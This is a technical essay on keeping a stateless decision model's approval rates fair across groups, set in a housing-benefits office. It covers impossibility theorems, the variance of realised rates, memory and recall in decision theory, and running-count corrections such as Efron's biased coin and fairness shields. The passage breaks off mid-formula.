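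If the process runs for a fixed number of steps, a policy without memory may have to change from one step to the next to match one with memory. A stateless model following such a policy would need to know the step number, but not what happened at earlier steps. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) use this kind of policy to match the expected behaviour of any policy with memory, but they also show that memory helps when the goal concerns a single run.

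The other qualification is that the theorems apply to a stateless model only if the current file contains everything that counts as the state. If the state includes how much of the housing budget is left, someone has to keep track of the balance and pass it to the model.

### Rules that cannot use the group

The law may prevent a rule from using group membership. Hou and Zhang cite American universities, which the Supreme Court has barred from using race in admissions. The averaging argument still works in these cases, because the fixed rule uses only the information that the official had, but the rules the law still allows may be bad.

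Suppose the office's model can use only the score in the table. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are more common in group A, and scores of 0.3 and 0.1 are more common in group B. A rule that approves high scores and refuses low ones therefore favours group A, and the only way to offset this is to approve some people with low scores. The most accurate rules with exactly equal rates make 96 mistakes per 200 applicants, compared with 56 when the rule can also use the applicant's group. One of these rules approves everyone with a score of 0.7, half of those with a score of 0.1 and nobody else. It refuses all the strongest applicants and is barely more accurate than refusing everyone, which makes 100 mistakes.

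Real files usually contain more clues. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that the best rules have the same basic form whether or not they can use the group: they adjust the threshold for each case according to the probability that the person belongs to each group. For two equally large groups, Zhang and colleagues' formula for parity amounts to approving a file if

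score + *c* × [ P(group B given file) − P(group A given file) ] ≥ 0.5,

where *c* is the constraint price. If the file states the group, the bracket is 1 for group B and −1 for group A, and the price of 0.2 gives the two thresholds in the table. If the file says nothing about the group beyond its share of the population, the bracket is zero and the rule makes no adjustment. Hou and Zhang show that the cost of leaving out the group comes from errors in predicting it. If the limit is also very strict, the resulting rule may be of little use for telling eligible people from ineligible ones.

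Relying on clues also creates problems. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes a simulated employer that has always hired on work experience alone. Men average about 11 years of experience and women about 5, so the employer has hired far more men. The researchers trained a model to bring the hiring rates closer together, with access to gender during training but not when it made decisions. The model used hair length as a substitute for gender, so it helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired.

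Lipton and colleagues also consider the case where other details reveal the group completely. A rule that uses those details can then do anything that a rule with direct access to the group could do. They argue that such a rule should be no less legally suspect. A language model that infers the group from an applicant's writing could come close to this case, and an auditor would find it harder to see what the model was doing.

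### Goals that no decider can meet together

A fixed rule can always achieve demographic parity or error-rate balance on its own. Zhang and colleagues observe that giving everyone the same decision satisfies either one exactly. The task becomes harder when the office also wants accurate decisions, or wants several kinds of equality at once.

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the gap between their approval rates is

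(share of A eligible − share of B eligible) × (TPR − FPR).

In the office's earlier month, when it approved 90 per cent of eligible and 10 per cent of ineligible applicants in both groups, the gap between the groups' approval rates was 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 points. To cut the gap to five points while keeping the error rates balanced, the office would have to reduce the difference between the TPR and the FPR to 0.25. A fixed rule could do this, for example by approving 55 per cent of eligible applicants and 30 per cent of ineligible ones, but no benefits office would want such a rule.

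The conflict that Chouldechova identified involves predictive parity, under which a positive decision is equally likely to be correct in each group. For the office, this means that the same share of approved applicants in each group must be eligible. If *p* is the share of a group that is eligible, PPV is the share of its approved applicants who are eligible, and FNR is its false negative rate, then

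FPR = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless every approval is correct or no eligible person is approved. The office's error rates were balanced, but its PPVs differed. In group A, 54 of the 58 people it approved were eligible (93 per cent), compared with 36 of 42 in group B (86 per cent). With a PPV of 90 per cent and an FNR of 10 per cent in both groups, its false positive rate would be 15 per cent in group A and about 7 per cent in group B.

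This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. The tool's maker, Northpointe, defended it by showing that it satisfied predictive parity, while ProPublica criticised its unequal error rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a tool with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

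Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7, for example, are positive cases. The second requires positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same of negative cases. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same share of positive cases or the scores predict every case perfectly.

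A short calculation shows why. Let *y* be the average score of positive cases and *z* the average score of negative cases, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its share of positive cases, *p*, so

*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *z*, which means *p* × (1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*) × *z*.

This is possible for two different values of *p* only if *y* = 1 and *z* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even if the three conditions hold only approximately, either the shares are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

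Memory doesn't resolve either conflict, so if a stateless model fails to satisfy all of these conditions at once, its lack of memory is not the cause. Chouldechova's equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any table of decisions and outcomes, including one that an official produced while watching the running totals. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

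### A model without a population of its own

Anthis and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose language model has a population in the required sense. A conventional tool for predicting reoffending serves one jurisdiction, so its developers can measure error rates among that jurisdiction's defendants. A language model may judge job applicants in one country, edit emails in another and answer medical questions in a third. The relevant groups differ between these tasks, and so does the proper use of information such as gender, which may be irrelevant to a loan but essential to a diagnosis. The training data doesn't provide a population either, because it is a huge collection of text rather than a table of people and their characteristics. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might face.

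The parity rule in the table can fail when it is used in a different town. Suppose a second town uses the same rule, but the two groups' score distributions are swapped. The rule then approves 30 per cent of group A and 83 per cent of group B, a gap of 53 points, although it produced no gap in the first town. Asking the developer to build equal approval rates into the model itself would therefore be a mistake, because no single pair of thresholds suits both towns.

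But the benefits office only needs the model to be fair among the people who apply to it for housing benefit, and it can measure how the model's verdicts are distributed among them. It can apply Hardt and colleagues' correction without knowing how the model produced its verdicts or what text it learned from. Both towns can use the same model, with each setting its own thresholds or its own probabilities of confirming and overturning verdicts. Anthis and colleagues don't rule out this reply. They accept that a language model could do any conventional prediction task, recommend evaluations tied to specific contexts, and say they did not develop their argument mathematically.

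This reply relies on whoever deploys the model, here the office, to collect data on its own applicants, choose the groups and the goal, and reset the rule if its population changes. The office also has to check the whole process, because Anthis and colleagues warn that combining two fair systems doesn't guarantee a fair result. If a second model chooses which approved families get a home first, equal approval rates won't ensure that both groups are housed at equal rates.

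## Why independent decisions leave the realised rate to chance

Two groups with equal expected approval rates will usually have different realised rates, and a stateless model can't correct the difference because it has no record of its past decisions. The likely size of the difference depends on how many people apply.

Suppose the benefits office's fixed rule approves 40 per cent of each group on average, and applicants arrive independently of one another. Before anyone opens the next file from group A, its chance of approval is p_A, whatever happened to the files before it. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of one decision is p_A(1 − p_A). The realised rate is the average of n_A such decisions, so its variance is p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A. The two groups' rates vary independently, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the gap is

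SD(gap) = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ].

With 50 applicants in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the groups' rates is √(0.24/50 + 0.24/50), or 9.8 percentage points, about twice the office's limit. A bell curve with that standard deviation gives the chance that the difference exceeds the limit.

| Applicants in each group | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap above five points |
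|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 points | 61% |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 11% |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | about 1 in 3 million |

The office needs about 740 applicants per group to have a 95 per cent chance of staying within the five-point limit. Extra applicants from one group can't make up for a shortage in the other. With 50 applicants from group B, the chance of exceeding the limit is still about 47 per cent even if group A has a million.

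Checking the rate more often makes a breach more likely. An office that has 500 applicants per group each month, and counts each month separately, has almost a three-in-four chance of at least one breach in a year. As numbers grow, the rate becomes steadier, but an exact quota becomes harder to hit. The chance of approving exactly 20 people out of 50 is 11 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for exactly 2,000 out of 5,000.

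Removing the model's randomness would not shrink the gap, because part of the variation comes from who happens to apply. For a fixed rule *f* with expected rate *p*, the variance of one decision splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var[ *f*(*x*) ] + E[ *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*)) ].

The first part of the variance comes from differences between files, and the second comes from the coin. The coin accounts for all of the variance if the rule gives every file a 40 per cent chance, and for none of it if the rule uses no coin. Under the previous section's parity rule, which approves 60 per cent of group B and tosses a coin only for scores of 0.3, the coin accounts for 28 per cent of the variance in that group. The total variance depends only on *p*, so every fixed rule with the same expected rates gives the gap the same standard deviation.

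### Goals for a single run

Mutti and colleagues study a general version of this problem, in which an agent should divide its time evenly among the states of its environment. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of one run that the agent spends in state *s*. Entropy, *H*(*d*) = −Σ *d*(*s*) log *d*(*s*), measures how even the shares are and is highest when they are all equal. The goal can then take two forms:

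- *H*( E[*d*] ), which averages the shares over all possible runs and then measures their evenness;
- E[ *H*(*d*) ], which measures the evenness of each run and then takes the average.

Memoryless policies are enough for the first goal if they can randomise, by the averaging argument in the previous section. For the second goal, there is always an optimal policy that uses the history and does not randomise. No memoryless policy is optimal for this goal when the best memoryless policy has to randomise.

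In one illustration, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit both. A memoryless agent can't tell which room it has already seen when it returns to the middle, so it tosses a fair coin each time. It goes left twice with probability ¼, right twice with probability ¼, and into each room once with probability ½, although Mutti and colleagues describe these three results as equally likely. Its visits are even on average, but half of its runs miss a room. An agent with memory visits both rooms in every run. If we count only which room the agent is in and use logarithms to base 2, the first goal has a value of 1 for both agents, while the second has a value of 1 with memory and ½ without.

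Mutti and colleagues' smallest test reduces the rooms to three states, a middle and two sides, and lasts nine steps. The agent with memory always achieved the best possible run because, each time it returned to the middle, it went next to the side it had not just left. The memoryless agent chose between the sides with equal probability and often did worse. Remembering a history of length two would be enough in this test, but in another, River Swim, remembering less than the full run worsens the result.

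The memoryless agents in these tests also lacked the step number. In the two rooms, a step number would solve the problem if every tour took the same time, because the agent could go left at the first step and right at the step when the first tour ends. If the environment has random events, the step number doesn't determine where the agent has been, and Mutti and colleagues note that policies that vary with the step can then fall short too.

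They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Even three states and nine steps allow up to 3⁹, or 19,683, sequences of states.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) examines which other goals depend on the difference between expected and actual runs. Goals that are linear in the visits do not, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If each wrongful payment costs the office £1,000, the expected cost is £1,000 times the expected number of wrongful payments. The size of a gap is not linear, because an eight-point gap in favour of group A in one year does not make up for an eight-point gap in favour of group B in another. With 50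 applicants per group and equal expected rates, the expected signed gap is zero, but the average size of the gap is 7.8 points.

If a planner optimises the expected distribution when the goal really concerns *n* runs, Mutti and colleagues bound the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

4*LT* √[ 2*S* log(4*T*/δ) / *n* ],

where *L* measures how sharply the goal responds to changes in the visits, *T* is the length of a run and *S* is the number of states. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. A run here is a whole episode, and an office that answers for one year has only one. Mutti and colleagues compare this to a trading strategy, which an investor can use only once in the real market, however well it performs on average over imagined ones.

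Longer runs do not always remove the effect of chance. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that chooses one of two states at the first step and stays there forever. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state. If the agent chooses by a fair coin toss, the expected shares are ½ and ½, and the sum of their squares is ½. Any actual run has shares of 1 and 0, so the sum is 1 however long the run lasts. They show that for long-run averages the difference between these two values disappears if no policy can trap the process in one of several separate parts of the environment. Independent decisions on a steady stream of applicants meet this condition, so the office's realised rates eventually converge to the expected ones. But if later steps count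 for less than earlier ones, the difference can persist even in an infinite run.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025), by the same researchers, compares the value of step numbers and memory. It gives a problem in which policies that vary with the step do strictly better than any fixed rule, and policies that use the history do better still. A running total of the agent's weighted visits to each combination of state and action can replace the full history. The paper also proves that planning remains NP-hard for smooth convex goals, using the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up exactly to a target. This shouldn't be an obstacle for the benefits office, because each approval adds exactly one to the count, and an official with the four totals can easily see which decision would narrow the gap.

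### The absent-minded driver

A simpler example separates the effects of forgetting from those of randomness. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home. Taking the first exit has a payoff of 0, taking the second has a payoff of 4, and driving past both leads to a motel with a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

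Without chance, the driver must do the same thing at both exits, which leads to 0 or 1. Choosing between those two plans at random before setting off can't yield more than 1 on average. But a driver who tosses a fresh coin at each exit sometimes passes the first and leaves at the second. If *q* is the probability of driving on at an exit, the expected payoff is

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*².

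The expected payoff is highest at *q* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A sign with the exit's number would raise the payoff to 4, and the driver would no longer need to choose at random.

Piccione and Rubinstein present the example as a paradox about changing plans. A driver who can't toss a coin to decide should plan to drive on at both exits. But on reaching an exit, the driver may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected payoff of 2. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when at an exit, but that this involves no inconsistency. The dispute matters little for a fixed rule, because the office chooses the rule in advance.

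Piccione and Rubinstein also recount an older interpretation, by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the forgetful decider is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act separately on simple instructions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to software, treating many running copies of one program as a single agent with imperfect recall. Its example is a recommendation system on many phones that are out of contact for a day. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the developer learns little, so each phone should randomise.

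In game theory, a player using a behaviour strategy makes an independent random draw at each decision, while a player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan once at the start. The driver does better with a behaviour strategy. *Games in Extensive Form*, a set of lecture notes, includes a case that favours a mixed strategy. A player chooses left or right twice, and at the second move has forgotten the first choice but knows which move it is. A single draw can select "left both times" or "right both times" with equal probability. Independent draws can't do this, because each draw would have to allow both left and right, which makes left followed by right possible too.

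Kuhn's theorem, published in 1953, establishes when a shared plan loses this advantage. In the form given by Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall. Perfect recall means that the players can remember everything they knew at earlier moves and every choice they made. "Equivalent" means that both strategies reach each point in the game with the same probability. The conversion sets

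P(action *a* here) = P(the plan leads here and chooses *a*) / P(the plan leads here).

A player with perfect recall can use this formula because earlier choices rule out some of the plans. Suppose the office has two identical files and wants to approve exactly one, with an even chance for each applicant. Under a shared plan, a single coin toss decides which file is approved. An official who remembers the first decision can get the same result one case at a time, by tossing a coin for the first file and giving the second the opposite answer. A stateless model can't make the second decision depend on the first, so it needs another way to get this result.

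| What each decision can use besides the file | Best chance of exactly one approval | Even chances for both applicants at that best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Does not arise |
| Private coin | ½ | Yes |
| Shared coin | 0 | Does not arise |
| Place in the queue | 1 | No |
| Place in the queue and a shared coin | 1 | Yes |
| Previous decision and a coin | 1 | Yes |

A shared coin alone doesn't help here, because two identical calls with the same coin give the same answer. If each call instead gets a private coin and the applicant's place in the queue, the model can guarantee exactly one approval only by always approving the applicant in the same place. If both applicants must have an even chance, the probability of exactly one approval falls back to ½.

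*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains why knowing the place in the queue helps. A player who knows how many actions have already been taken can tell successive points in the same game apart. This player is therefore not absent-minded, unlike the driver who cannot distinguish the exits. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, show that without absent-mindedness a plan with no randomness can do at least as well as any behaviour strategy.

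But a queue number doesn't restore everything the decider has forgotten. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) compare the best results a player can achieve with and without perfect recall. In single-player games, they trace the whole loss from imperfect recall to absent-mindedness and outside chance events. For the benefits office, the main outside chance event is who applies. The decider can tell from a queue number how many files came before, but not how strong they were.

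### What can stand in for memory

The simplest substitute is a serial number within each group. For a target rate *p*, the rule approves case *i* if

⌊*i* × *p*⌋ > ⌊(*i* − 1) × *p*⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means the whole part of a number. With *p* = 0.4, the products are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the rule approves the third and fifth cases, followed by the eighth and tenth. After *i* cases, the number of approvals is ⌊*i* × *p*⌋, which is always within one of its target. Twenty applicants per group are therefore enough to guarantee a gap below five points, and the guarantee also covers every later moment. Independent decisions needed about 740 per group for a 95 per cent chance at a single check.

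The model is still stateless, because the number is part of the file. The software that receives applications now keeps the hidden count. It counts arrivals rather than decisions, but under this rule the number of arrivals determines the number of approvals. Many copies of the model can therefore work in parallel and in any order without sharing their results. The method fails if the numbers are wrong or if too many applicants withdraw before a decision. The rule can't correct for either problem, as a program that kept a running count of decisions could.

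To give every applicant the same chance in advance, the office can draw one random number *u* between 0 and 1 at the start of the year and include it in every call. The rule then approves the case with serial number *i* if ⌊*i* × *p* + *u*⌋ > ⌊(*i* − 1) × *p* + *u*⌋. Before the draw, each case has an approval probability of exactly *p*, and the number of approvals still stays within one of its target. This is a mixed strategy, in which *u* selects the plan. Serial numbers still make the results predictable. With *p* = 0.4, the pattern repeats every five cases, so anyone who sees five results in a row can predict the rest.

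Clinical trials use a less predictable method to keep treatment groups balanced. A statistician prepares a list in blocks, each with a fixed number of places for every treatment in random order, and hides it from the doctors who enrol patients. The office could do the same with a separate list for each group, using blocks of ten slots, four marked "approve" and six marked "refuse". Each block can be arranged in 210 ways. The number of approvals is exactly on target at the end of every block and never more than 2.4 away from it within a block. Whoever holds the list keeps the hidden count by tracking which slot comes next. Someone who has seen the first nine results in a block can still work out the tenth, so trials often vary the size of their blocks.

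Hashing needs no count, but it doesn't control the realised rate either. A hash function converts an identifier, such as an application number, into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The office could approve a borderline file if its hash falls in the lowest 40 per cent of possible values. An auditor could reproduce the result, and an applicant could not get a new draw by having the same application reprocessed. A secret key in the calculation would stop people from searching for a lucky identifier. However, the hashes of different applications behave like independent coin tosses, so the standard deviation of the gap is unchanged.

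The office could also wait until the end of the month and decide the cases together. The model would score each file in a separate call, and a small program would then rank the scores within each group and approve the top 40 per cent. The program would have the whole month's list, so it could count approvals exactly and still choose the files with the highest scores.

These methods differ greatly in how well they identify eligible people. The table uses the previous section's population, with 100 applicants from each group and a target of 60 per cent for both.

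| Method | Who keeps the count | Approvals in each group after 100 cases | Expected mistakes among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rule with a private coin or a hash | Nobody | 60 on average, standard deviation 4.9 | 56 |
| Serial number for every file | Software that numbers the files | 60 | 100 |
| Blocks of ten slots | Holder of the list | 60 | 100 |
| Monthly batch, ranked by score | Program that ranks the scores | 60 | about 57 |

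Serial numbers and slots ignore the contents of the file, so they lead to as many mistakes as refusing everyone. Ignoring the contents is a virtue in a clinical trial, where the choice of treatment must not depend on the patient's condition, but it would be indefensible in a benefits office. The office could instead decide the clear cases on their merits and use serial numbers only for the borderline ones. In group B, that would replace the coin flip for files scoring 0.3 and reduce the standard deviation from 4.9 to 4.2 approvals without adding any mistakes. The remaining variation would come from how many strong and weak files arrive.

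Batches remove that variation as well by moving the threshold each month to fit the applicants. On average, the office refuses about two people in group A with scores of 0.7 each month whom it would have approved under the fixed threshold, because that month's applicants were strong. Smaller batches shorten the wait but make the threshold less stable. If the office ranked 25 people per group each week, extra mistakes would rise from about one per 200 applicants to about two. A batch can't help someone who needs an answer today, and neither batches nor serial numbers on their own let the office adjust if its budget is running out sooner than planned.

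## Correcting the rate with a running count

Unlike serial numbers and blocks, a program that counts decisions as the office makes them can react to the decisions made so far. The program can change the language model's decision before it takes effect, so the model can stay stateless.

### Efron's biased coin

An early example is the biased coin that Efron (1971), in *Forcing a Sequential Experiment to be Balanced*, proposed for clinical trials. Patients join a trial one at a time, and each needs one of two treatments straight away. Let *D* be the number of patients on treatment A minus the number on treatment B. The next patient gets treatment A with probability

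- ½ if *D* = 0;
- *p* if *D* < 0;
- 1 − *p* if *D* > 0.

Here *p* is greater than one half, and 2/3 is a common choice. Whenever the trial is out of balance, the coin moves *D* towards zero by an average of 2*p* − 1 per patient. A fair coin doesn't correct imbalances, so the variance of *D* grows by one with every patient. Markaryan and Rosenberger (2010), in *Exact properties of Efron's biased coin randomization procedure*, derived the exact distribution of *D*. The table gives its standard deviation after 100 patients and how often someone could correctly guess the next treatment by always naming the one with fewer patients. The row for 2/3 uses their long-run formulas.

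| Probability of favouring the treatment that is behind | Standard deviation of *D* | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fair coin) | 10.0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 58% |
| 2/3 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 72% |

With *p* = 2/3, the two treatments have equal numbers of patients after 100 assignments about half the time, compared with 8 per cent of the time for a fair coin. They differ by six or more patients 3 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a fair coin. Markaryan and Rosenberger find that the imbalance levels off by about 75 to 100 patients. As a share of all patients, it therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while under a fair coin it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

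This correction makes the next treatment easier to guess. A doctor who guesses it may choose whom to enrol accordingly, which is the bias that randomisation should prevent. But as long as *p* is below 1, the doctor cannot be certain of any assignment, as they could be of the last places in a block.

Efron's coin ignores differences between patients, so the benefits office should use something like it only for borderline files. Under the earlier parity rule, the office tosses a coin for applicants in group B who score 0.3. Suppose it instead approves everyone with that score while group B's running rate is below 60 per cent, and refuses them while it is above. The standard deviation after 100 applicants is then less than 1.5 approvals, compared with 4.9 for the coin toss and 4.2 for serial numbers, and the expected number of mistakes hardly changes.

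### Fairness shields

A fairness shield does this more generally and accounts for the cost of each correction. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places the shield between a model and the people it judges. For each person, the shield receives only the group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, then issues the final decision. It must ensure that the gap between the groups is within the limit at the end of the window, whatever happens, while keeping the expected total cost of overrides as low as possible.

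To plan ahead, the shield needs the probability of each kind of next case. Let *v* be the lowest expected cost of finishing the window fairly from a given set of counts. At the end of the window, *v* is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that,

*v*(counts) = Σ P(next case) × min{ *v*(counts if the shield follows the model), *c* + *v*(counts if it overrides) },

where the sum runs over the possible next cases and *c* is the cost of overriding the model on that case. Working backwards from the last case gives the best decision at every point. This method is called dynamic programming.

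Suppose two applicants remain, both from group B, and the office will meet its limit only if it approves at least one of them. The model recommends approval for 40 per cent of such applicants, a borderline refusal for 30 per cent and a clear refusal for 30 per cent. The penalty for overriding a refusal is 1 if it is borderline and 4 if it is clear. If the shield lets the first refusal stand, it must approve the last applicant, at an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.5. The shield should therefore override a borderline first refusal, for a penalty of 1, but let a clear one stand. It must then approve the last applicant even if the model clearly refuses that person too.

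For demographic parity, the shield needs only the four counts of applications and approvals by group, because histories with the same counts require the same decisions from then on. After 100 cases, the four counts have 176,851 possible combinations, compared with more than 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of groups and decisions. Cano and colleagues computed a shield for a 100-case window in about a second.

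The guarantee covers every possible run, even if the assumed probabilities are wrong, in which case the shield only interferes more than it had to. Cano and colleagues tested shields on models trained on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, with limits from 5 to 20 points. The models broke the parity limit at the end of the window in 44 per cent of cases without a shield and in none with one. At a limit of 10 points, the shields reduced average accuracy by less than 9 per cent in every setting. When the goal was equal opportunity instead, the loss was above 50 per cent in two of the seven settings.

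A guarantee for every run can also force strange decisions. If 99 people apply from group A and one from group B, group B's approval rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. To stay within five points, the shield has to refuse or approve nearly everyone in group A. Such windows are rare when both groups apply often, but an office with a small minority group would do better to lengthen the window than to enforce the limit on so few people.

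### When one window follows another

Resetting the counts after each window can let a large gap build up. Suppose one applicant from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first window, and the office refuses them all. In the second, 99 apply from group A and one from group B, and the office approves them all. The gap within each window is zero, but over both windows the office has approved 99 of 100 applicants from group A and one of 100 from group B.

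Cano and colleagues consider three ways to handle a series of windows:

- Static-Fair shields reuse the same shield and start each window with fresh counts. The overall gap is sure to stay within the limit if equal numbers apply from each group in every window.
- Static-BW shields keep each group's rate inside a fixed band, such as 50 to 55 per cent. If every window's rate is in the band, so is the overall rate. A five-point band needs at least 20 applicants from each group in every window, because smaller groups may have no possible rate inside it.
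- Dynamic shields carry the old counts forward and compute a new plan at the start of each window.

In parity tests with ten windows of 50 people, Static-Fair shields met the overall limit in 96 per cent of runs and Static-BW shields in 83 per cent. Dynamic shields always met it and generally lost the least accuracy when the conditions for their guarantees held. An office that is accountable for its totals since January has little reason to reset its counts each month.

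### Energy shields

All these shields decide deterministically whether to override a decision. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano and colleagues make the override random, with a probability that rises as the running rate moves away from a chosen point. Trial statisticians had tried a similar idea. *Selecting a Biased-Coin Design* (2014) describes "adjustable" coins, introduced by Baldi Antognini and Giovagnoli, which favour the treatment with fewer patients more strongly as the difference in patient numbers grows.

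In the advertising example, let *p* be the model's own probability of showing the first company's advertisement, and let *m* be that company's share of placements so far. An energy function ζ gives the probability of an override. It is zero at a pivot κ and rises on both sides. Below the pivot, the shield may change placements that go to the second company; above it, those that go to the first. The probability that the next placement goes to the first company is therefore

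- *p* + (1 − *p*) × ζ(*m*) if *m* ≤ κ;
- *p* × (1 − ζ(*m*)) if *m* > κ.

If *z*(*t*) is 1 when the first company gets placement *t* and 0 otherwise, the share changes by

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*t* − 1) + [ *z*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 1) ] / *t*.

The first company's share settles where it equals the probability that the next placement goes to that company. This point lies between *p* and the pivot. For a model with *p* = 0.65 to settle at a share of 0.5, the energy there must be 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, since 0.65 × (1 − 0.23) is about 0.5. The pivot must therefore be below 0.5. With that setting, the share converges to 0.5 with probability one, and the shield overrides 0.65 − 0.5, or 15 per cent, of decisions in the long run.

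For the short term, Cano and colleagues prove that if the pivot and *p* both lie between *L* and *U*, then after a short burn-in

P( *m*(*t*) outside [*L*, *U*] ) ≤ exp( −*t*(*L* − μ)²/32 ) + exp( −*t*(*U* − μ)²/32 ),

where μ is the point at which the share settles. This bound falls quickly in the end but is very loose at first. For a range of 0.4 to 0.6 around one half, it drops below 5 per cent only after about 11,800 decisions, although a fair coin with no shield gets there after about 100. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the risk exactly for an initial stretch and use the bound only for what follows. A search then finds the gentlest energy function that keeps the total risk below the level the operator accepts.

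The same method works for two groups, using the gap between their approval rates instead of the share. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the office's model approves 58 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B. To reduce the gap to five percentage points, the shield would settle at overturning about 9.5 per cent of approvals in group A and 9.5 per cent of refusals in group B. In the long run, this is the kind of fixed random correction that Hardt and colleagues apply to a model's verdicts. The count also strengthens the correction whenever chance makes the gap too wide.

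That push fades as visitors accumulate if the deviation stays a fixed number of cases. With κ = 0.5 and ζ(*m*) = 4(*m* − 0.5)², a lead of ten placements gives an override probability of 1 per cent after 100 visitors and one in a million after 10,000. Efron's coin corrects equally strongly in both cases. Wei (1978) intended the fading in *The Adaptive Biased Coin Design for Sequential Experiments*, whose design forces balance in small trials and approaches a fair coin in large ones. An energy shield therefore suits a target rate better than an exact quota.

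If *p* is unknown, the shield can estimate it from the model's original recommendations and still reach the target. If *p* keeps changing, no shield of this kind can guarantee that the share converges to a single value, but the shield can guarantee that it ends up within a range. With the energy function just given, that range is 0.25 to 0.75, whatever the model does.

Cano and colleagues compared the shields on 18 combinations of dataset and trained model, processing 500 people in each run. The figures are averages.

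| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shields had the smallest final gap, but they also had a stricter target. All three types had a running limit of 15 points, and only the energy shields were also supposed to end within 7.5. The Dynamic shields met their limit with about a quarter as many overrides as the energy shields. In a separate test with a single share, the older shields could also meet the stricter target, but only with far more overrides. An energy shield is therefore useful mainly to an office that wants its rates to keep moving closer together, not just stay within a limit.

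### How much to remember

Even for a million applicants, the four counts fit in ten bytes. But a count that can grow forever needs unlimited memory. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track how well each party has done only if there are finitely many possible results and a finite-state machine can determine which one applies. Unlimited totals don't meet this condition, but the researchers note that a real process may end long before the memory limit matters. Checking fairness every *p* steps requires one more small counter, which resets to zero after each check.

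Without a written rule, a system has to learn how to use the counts, which is harder. Alamdari and colleagues simulate a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, and a doughnut is wasted if its customer is away from the counter. The server learns by trial and error, with a score that rewards even totals across customers. One version stores every customer's total, another stores only how far each total is above the lowest, and a third keeps no separate record but uses a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from step to step.

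The paper's own method, FairQCM, also stores the full totals, but it learns more from each step. After giving a doughnut to one customer, it calculates what the new totals and score would have been if the earlier totals had been different, and trains on those imagined cases too. It can do this because the rule for updating the totals is known. FairQCM had the highest fairness score in this test and also did best in the lending simulation, where every method reached the required 10 per cent profit. Its advantage in the doughnut shop came from training, since it had exactly the same memory as one of the methods it beat.

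Full totals cause more trouble over long periods. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, replace the total with a discounted one:

*Z*(*t*) = γ × *Z*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*),

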